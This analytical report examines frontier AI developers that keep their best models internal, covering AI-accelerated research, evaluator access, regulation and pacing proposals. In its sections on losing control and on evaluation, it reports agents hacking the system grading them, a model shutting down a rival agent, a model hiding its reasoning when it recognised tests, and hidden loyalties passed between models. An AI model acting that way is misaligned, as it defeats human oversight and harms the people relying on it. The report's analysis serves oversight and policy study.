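Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, and its researchers start using it to build the next one. A researcher asks it to test twenty variations on a training method. The model writes the code for each variation, starts the experiments on the company's chips, fixes the ones that crash and reports which worked. Other copies of the model write practice problems for its successor or check each other's code. The researchers decide which results are worth trying at full scale. By summer the company has a better model, and copies of it take over the work.

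The public could get the January model in February, in July or never, and the process inside the company would be much the same.

Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer was adding over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. For comparison, AI generated a little over a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues.

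Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", or say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. It also sells Claude as a programming tool, so the figure helps advertise the product. But the amount of computing power it uses suggests that the internal use is real. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic calculates the value at the prices customers pay, which are several times the cost of running the model.

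*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes closing the loop as Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that believes this would presumably keep the loop running even if a government stopped it from releasing anything.

### How much faster does the research go?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data about training, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the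 true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading of that estimate, Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before if its researchers had no help from AI.

The models improve twice as fast, which is a big effect but much smaller than one might expect from the other numbers. Engineers add 45 times as much code, and in informal polls staff estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, though METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right about their own work, a large training run would still take months, experiments would still compete for the same chips, and somebody would still have to choose which ones to run.

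There are also reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate progress on everything else. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he argues that publishing the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

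The estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development depends on its unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. When METR reported on 5 November, all three were better than anything the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and adding newer models raised this to 1.9.

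Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. A lasting ban on release would hide even that jump from the public.

### What the models still can't do

METR also measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. For the best public models, this was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was as much as 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer whose internal models were six months ahead of the public ones would have a time horizon about three times as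 long.

Most of those tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so developers can easily reward a model for getting them right. This is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

METR also tried some tasks of this kind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

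This fits what METR found at Anthropic, where researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. For now, a developer that lost many of its researchers couldn't simply hand their jobs to its models.

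### Chips, staff and users

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and about 7% to serving free users. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

A release ban would give each company a one-time increase in computing power for research. If nobody outside could use Claude, Anthropic could give its researchers up to 50% more. The compute behind notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, so that increase equals only three or four months of ordinary growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so it could have doubled its research compute, which equals about six months of growth.

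A company can stop sales without dismissing anyone, but a ban based on nationality can lock out its own researchers, as happened at Anthropic for two weeks in June. A permanent ban of this kind would do serious damage. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of the foreign graduates have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the June order didn't cover, so the loss would be smaller than these figures suggest. But the researchers a company did lose could take their experience to a developer outside the regime.

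Anthropic hired quickly, growing from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, but it could recruit from all over the world, and new staff take time to become good at frontier research. A government could avoid most of this damage by clearing researchers individually, though it would have to clear thousands of them and some would refuse.

Losing users would probably hurt more slowly. Stix and colleagues argue that developers often discover a model's capabilities, including harmful ones, by using it and giving early users access. Released models also tend to go through more testing than those kept in-house. Without outside access, the weakness Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5's safeguards might have lasted much longer.

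But the developer's staff also use its models, and they run an enormous number of tasks. A company full of programmers and AI researchers would still learn quickly about its models' mistakes in programming and AI research, though it would learn much less about mistakes in medicine, law or accounting. Its models might therefore fall behind on ordinary professional work while still improving at the work needed to build their successors. Trusted partners could supply some of the missing feedback if the regime allowed them.

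### Would companies choose to stop selling?

A government might not need to force developers to cut back on release. Stix and colleagues give two main reasons why a developer could choose to do so.

A company might keep a model to itself for two reasons. First, the model may be worth more inside the company. AI researchers are scarce and very expensive, so if a model could do their work, a company with a few hundred researchers might get the equivalent of millions. Selling access might then look like a poor use of the chips. Second, if the first company to reach artificial general intelligence will win most of the market, it makes little sense to sell rivals a tool that helps them get there. A company might also hide its progress so that rivals don't speed up.

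In 2025, there were only a few known examples of AI companies keeping advanced models internal, or planning to. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished a voice-copying model more than a year before the public could use it. It gave safety as a reason in both cases. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, planned to make superintelligence its only product, so everything it built before then would presumably stay internal.

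Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from frontier companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected companies to release them, and six expected something in between, for example that it would vary by company.

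These were the most common arguments:

| Argument | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Keep it in: release would help competitors | 12 |
| Keep it in: chips are scarce and research needs them | 10 |
| Keep it in: others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Release it: the company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Release it: governments wouldn't let companies keep it to themselves | 7 |

One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A start-up founder replied, in effect, that companies can't think like this because they have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

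Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the exact proportions don't mean much. A year later, the founder seems to have been closer to the truth. Claude and GPT models already do a lot of AI research, and the public can buy versions of them. But Anthropic had three better models in-house by October, so the other side was partly right. The expectation about governments has been the least accurate so far. Seven participants thought a government might stop a company from keeping powerful AI to itself, and one imagined an FBI raid. In 2026 the US government instead delayed releases and mostly left internal use alone.

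One participant described a compromise in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells smaller models distilled from it. The company would earn money without giving rivals the original to learn from. It would then find a government ban on releasing its best model much easier to accept, provided the ban allowed the smaller ones.

### How long would the money last?

Until recently, investors paid for most of Anthropic's progress because they expected large sales later. The company had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, when its operating loss was almost $3 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.6 billion and lost $8.1 billion. The large sales have now come. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the company's first operating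 profit, close to $1 billion.

A developer can therefore build frontier models for years without earning much, but only if investors believe it will be allowed to sell them. A lasting ban would destroy that belief, and the developer would have to rely on the money it already had. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account. Investors then bought about $81 billion of shares in its November stock market listing, according to the Associated Press. If the company received all of that money, it would have about $212 billion.

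Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. About $3 billion of this went to marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude, most of which would stop if sales did. That leaves about $14 billion for six months, or $28 billion a year, assuming the chips that now serve customers are used for research instead.

But Anthropic has ordered far more computing power than it uses now. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Staff and other costs add about $10 billion a year at the early 2026 rate. The largest contract, with SpaceXAI, costs about $37 billion a year, and Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. It can't easily get out of the other four.

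It might also keep selling older models. If each quarter these brought in half of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, it would have about $27 billion a year left after partner fees and marketing.

| Situation | Yearly shortfall | Time on $131 billion | Time on $212 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 spending, no sales | $28 billion | 4.7 years | 7.6 years |
| All five contracts delivered, no sales | $113 billion | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
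| The same, but SpaceXAI contract cancelled | $76 billion | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| The same, plus sales of older models | $49 billion | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |

These are rough estimates that ignore interest, new investment and smaller contracts. The suppliers will take a few years to deliver all the chips, so costs will rise gradually. If Anthropic couldn't sell anything, it could probably keep going for two or three years, or longer if it could sell its older models. It could make the money last longer by renegotiating with Amazon and Google, which are major investors as well as suppliers and would lose a lot if it failed.

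Google could withstand a strict ban on AI sales because its parent company makes well over $100 billion a year in profit, mostly from advertising. Developers that do nothing but AI would run out of money first, so the ban could leave a regime with fewer members than it started with.

### What happens when compute stops growing

Losing outside revenue would affect progress before the company ran out of money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue from better models buys the compute for still better ones. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a ban today would hardly affect the chips it receives next year. After that, it would have a good reason to stop ordering more.

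Suppose that each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds, and developers use about four times as much compute as the year before. Together these make training about 12 times as effective each year, which is 3.6 doublings. If compute stopped growing, better methods alone would provide 1.6 doublings a year. Progress would continue at a bit less than half its former rate, assuming that each doubling adds about the same amount of capability.

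AI research assistants could make up for much of this. If they doubled how fast methods improved, the methods alone would provide 3.2 doublings a year, nearly 90% of the old total. METR's estimate makes such a speedup plausible, though it concerns overall progress at a company whose compute was still growing quickly. Researchers need chips to test ideas and to run the AI models that generate them, so methods would probably improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. A developer cut off from the market would most likely keep improving its AI, but more slowly after a year or two.

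### If governments paid

State funding would remove the main weakness of a closed regime. Anthropic's costs, at $113 billion a year, would be a little over a tenth of US defence spending. A government that considered frontier AI vital to national security could pay that for one developer. Paying for three or four would be much harder, which might push a government towards a single project like the one MacAskill proposes.

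The developer would then have to persuade politicians to fund it every year, instead of persuading customers to buy its products. It might find this easier, since a government can keep paying for a weapons programme that earns nothing. But a government might take years to notice that a model is disappointing, which a company learns quickly when it loses customers. Public money would also tend to bring tighter security and restrictions on foreign staff, which Belfield expects to slow research.

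Sales to approved customers could fund part of the development. About 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year on Claude, according to Hindustan Times. If only they could use it, Anthropic would keep at least $2.5 billion a year, and probably much more, since some of them must spend far above the minimum. It would also keep some demanding users. Most of the proposed regimes would allow some sales, so a complete loss of revenue is close to the worst case.

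### The record since June

Capabilities kept rising after the government switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, set a record of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it in November with 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, a rate at which the 5-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 would have taken about four months instead of the roughly two it took.

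One would expect this if release matters little to development, but 18 days is far too short to test the idea. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, so the training had probably started before the shutdown. It had bought the chips long before, and its staff kept working, apart from the foreign employees whom the order briefly shut out. Even if Anthropic had lost all its revenue for those 18 days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion, less than 2% of the money it had in October. It lost less than that because customers could still use its older models. Investors also had reason to expect that the government would lift the order soon, and the order didn't apply to OpenAI or Google.

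Revenue growth did slow after the shutdown, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to unpopular models, Fable's rules about keeping customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI. The shutdown may also have made some customers warier of relying on Claude, but nobody can separate that effect from the other causes.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a slightly better test. From April, Anthropic limited its best model to about 50 organisations, and two months later it had a better one. But it was still selling other Claude models to everyone else, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter. No frontier developer has gone a full year without selling a model close to its best, so the effect of losing that income can only be estimated.

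## Could anyone slow or check the permitted developers?

When a developer keeps its best models to itself, most of the evidence about them stays inside the company too. The company could lose control of its models, or the people in charge of the models could use them to seize power, before anyone outside noticed.

### Losing control

The security breach at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a small example of the first danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minor, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

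METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that study, reports that METR analysed 44 incidents of misbehaviour. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run without the company's permission, but couldn't have made it very robust. If the length of the tasks that models can complete has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it has grown more than fivefold since then, so METR's conclusion about robustness may already be out of date.

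### Seizing power

A coup normally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the strongest published argument that AI could remove this protection. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to one person, sell them to the army and later use them to seize power. Since models help to train their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them.

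That last possibility matters most here, because a restricted regime deliberately gives a few people something nobody else has. The less the members release, the bigger their advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. The first two routes they describe need AI that can do the jobs of most soldiers and officials, which no current model can, but the third might work with much less capable AI.

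One reply is that a few developers are easier to supervise than many. A government can put inspectors in five companies but not in five hundred, and it has no way to supervise anonymous people running downloaded weights. David Sacks rejects this reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

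Having few developers makes supervision easier only if the supervisor is independent of them. In Belfield's or MacAskill's project, the US government would be supervising a developer that it largely controlled. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a similar complaint about Amodei's plans from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off. Several supervisors would be safer than one, which is a good argument for MacAskill's version, where every founding government gets a kill switch.

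### What the law covers

Most AI law applies when a product reaches customers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how well the main American and European rules cover models that never reach customers. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants, and with medicine, where companies must submit their trial plans before testing a drug. The table adds an Illinois law from July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require independent audits.

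| Law | What it requires for internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Quarterly confidential risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No register of the developers it covers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Quarterly confidential risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
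| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | The audits start only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| Federal AI risk evaluation bill, introduced in 2025 | Code, data and weights on request | Its ban on non-compliant deployment stops at the company's door |

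State laws in California and New York require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. But neither law defines "extensively", so a company could describe months of heavy use as ongoing research.

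The EU law probably applies too. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", and its exemption for scientific research is narrow. Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to speed up work on commercial models shouldn't qualify for the exemption. But they read the law as applying to internal deployment in the EU, and the leading American companies do most of their research in California.

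A second gap is that an internal model can keep changing after it is assessed. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February it trains the model on its own code, gives it permission to start experiments, and lets it direct other models. Each change is small, and the company decides whether it is big enough to report. By March the model may be able to do far more than the assessment covered. A product on the market changes less often, because customers want it to stay stable.

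The third gap is that regulators could demand a model's weights under the federal bill only if they already knew that the model existed and that the bill covered its developer. New York's register partly fixes this by listing developers, but not their internal models. When companies do report, California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

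None of the state rules in the table requires a company to get permission before using a model internally. The rules are also slow to take effect. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. If that happens in 2027, the first Illinois audits would come afterwards.

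In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, Dean Ball doesn't yet support mandatory standards, because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. But he says that the public relies mostly on faith in the companies, and that no specific legal limits apply to what they do with self-improving systems.

### A waiting period for new models

In his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September and 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes rules that would apply inside the companies. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he still rejects a full pause.

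In the September essay, Amodei first asks companies to accept permanent outside evaluators. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, but this could conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. He says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would carry out risk assessments, government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, so a model that crossed a capability threshold would need better safeguards before the company could continue. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set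 the thresholds.

The agency could also extend the law's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a much more capable model on 1 March. Its safety researchers could use the model immediately, but the people building the next one would have to keep using an older model until May. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. It would also give people time to study the new model before it was used to build the next one.

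METR's doubling time gives a rough idea of the effect. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 60-day-old model has a time horizon about 32% shorter than a new one. The gap is 8% at 14 days and 43% at 90 days. Under Amodei's law, researchers would therefore have slightly older but still very good AI assistants. The wait would matter more if progress got faster, because a 90-day-old model would then be further behind.

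The rule has a loophole because it would apply only to a "much more capable" model. If each of the three models Anthropic finished between July and October were only a little better than the last, perhaps none would trigger the wait, even if the third were much better than the model Anthropic started with. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

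### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is milder, and Amodei admits it is far less than he wants the law to require. He calls his company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic says it used the delay to move dozens of people from research teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it is now shifting more than 100 in that direction, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It says it also fixed over 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its weights.

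But smaller research projects continue during the delay, so Anthropic will start the next training run with better methods than it had in November. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, six weeks of progress makes the same chips about 13% more effective. The next model will arrive later, but it may be slightly better.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so the November announcement wasn't entirely new. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

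Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day it was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the essay. A six-week delay is still meaningful in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back some training for a few weeks, although the industry as a whole has sped up.

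### Evaluators inside the company

Placing an outside evaluator in the company's offices could address some of these objections. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators station supervisors inside large banks. The evaluator could look at the training plan in October, check in December that the run hadn't started, and see which model the research team was using.

Six METR employees now do this kind of work at Anthropic. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may object publicly to a removal without revealing what Anthropic took out. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that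 studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

Critics say evaluators are getting less access than promised. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of a model's architecture. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have valuable secrets to protect. Reuters reported that the two companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies also choose their own evaluators, whereas banks generally can't choose their government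 supervisors.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since competitors would read a public report too. A government inspector could see the secrets and report privately to a regulator, but then the public would have to trust the regulator. METR's arrangement gives the public more information, as long as the redactions stay narrow.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claims

METR's reviews give some idea of what outsiders can learn. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports that the assessment covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model Anthropic was using internally. In one experiment, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

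METR published its review of that assessment on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk really was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

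If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may not stay low for long at a company whose models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR found a similar problem in May, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk from automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

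METR can publish a criticism, but it can't stop Anthropic from using a model, and the company's own rules may not stop it either. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. He also says the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with state law contains nothing binding about internal use.

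### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a maximum capability level for their models and not exceed it until researchers can monitor them better. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

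He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

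Perplexity improves smoothly, and developers already measure it during pretraining. But Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI calculates its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay, adds that the limits should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei wants regulators to make the final decision, while OpenAI mentions no specific role for government.

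OpenAI's experience suggests that voluntary limits are not enough on their own. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks in September to improve security and run more tests. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, identified about half of the tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when it recognised that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't tell whether its rivals were being equally careful.

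### Would the rules protect the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the current race is dangerous but doesn't think its leaders should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. Le Pogam thinks rules for frontier companies would let those with the most lawyers shut out everyone else.

Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, so a start-up would have no new duties until it reached the frontier. The effect on frontier companies would depend on the law's wording. If the wait applied only to models better than anything the industry had built, followers would benefit, because a company in second place could build a model as good as the leader's and use it immediately. If each company had to wait after every big improvement on its own last model, everyone would slow down together and the leader would probably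 stay ahead.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports all three principles, on risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but doubts they are strong enough, because a determined company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei writes in the November essay that states should be free to go further. Anthropic had promised to rewrite that part of the bill, so Amodei's position may have changed, or the draft may have been careless.

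David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in October, thinks rules alone aren't enough. He wants companies to develop a real safety culture, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. But a company with a poor safety culture most needs outside rules, so his argument seems more like a reason to have both.

For now, Amodei's law has little support from the White House. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The proposal has more support among people who build the models. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that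 the government should prepare that option now, even though nobody knows yet whether it will be needed.

Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but his version would worsen the problem of secrecy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The public would then see slower progress while the companies' internal models kept improving at the same pace.

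### What outsiders could verify

A government can watch a non-member by looking for a large new data centre, but this doesn't work well for a permitted developer, which already has the chips and plenty of lawful uses for them. Running at 40% of their top speed, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 hours. Just 1% of them could do it in seven weeks, and nobody looking at the buildings would notice.

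Bigger runs are harder to hide. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, would occupy a tenth of those chips for about eight months. An inspector with access to records of which chips worked together, and for how long, would probably detect the run. The cloud companies that rent Anthropic and OpenAI most of their hardware could supply some of those records. Google owns its chips, so inspectors would need access to Google itself.

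Inspectors could also check what a run was for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. The developer keeps the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later copy. If a recorded fingerprint doesn't belong to any declared training run, the inspector knows that the developer's declarations are incomplete.

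Checking a limit on capability, unlike a limit on compute, requires testing the finished model. Capability limits don't loosen as methods improve, whereas compute limits allow more capable models every year. But models can increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaved differently during a test could pass without being safe.

The waiting period would be harder to verify than a large training run. When a researcher asks a model to fix some code, the chips do much the same work as when a customer asks. An evaluator would have to examine internal logs to see who used which model. Even then, many tasks fit only partly within Amodei's exemption for safety work. A model that finds a fault in the training software might make the next model both safer and more capable, and the company would decide how to label the task.

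Research on better methods is the hardest thing to check, because much of it happens in small experiments and in people's heads. Scher notes that many useful ideas need only a few chips, so an inspector who counted only large training runs would miss them. Interviews and whistleblowers would help, and a permitted developer has a limited number of researchers to interview.

Evaluators could also compare each new model with its predecessor. If the new model is much better but used the same amount of compute, the company has probably found better methods or better data. This comparison would come too late to stop the research, but it could show that the company was exceeding an agreed pace. It would also take time, as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic did. At present METR may not see the models' architecture, so it could miss some of the most important changes between models.

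## Would other states accept being left out?

A restricted regime needs the states it excludes to accept it, at least grudgingly. China matters most because it comes closest to being able to build frontier models without anyone's permission. Countries such as Germany, Japan and India couldn't do that alone, but some of these middle powers make things the regime's members need, and together they might be able to run their own frontier project.

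### What China could do from outside

An excluded China could keep building its own models, copy American ones, publish its models for everyone else to use, or retaliate. A chip shortage limits how fast it can build models, but American officials say China compensates for much of that shortage through distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of American ones.

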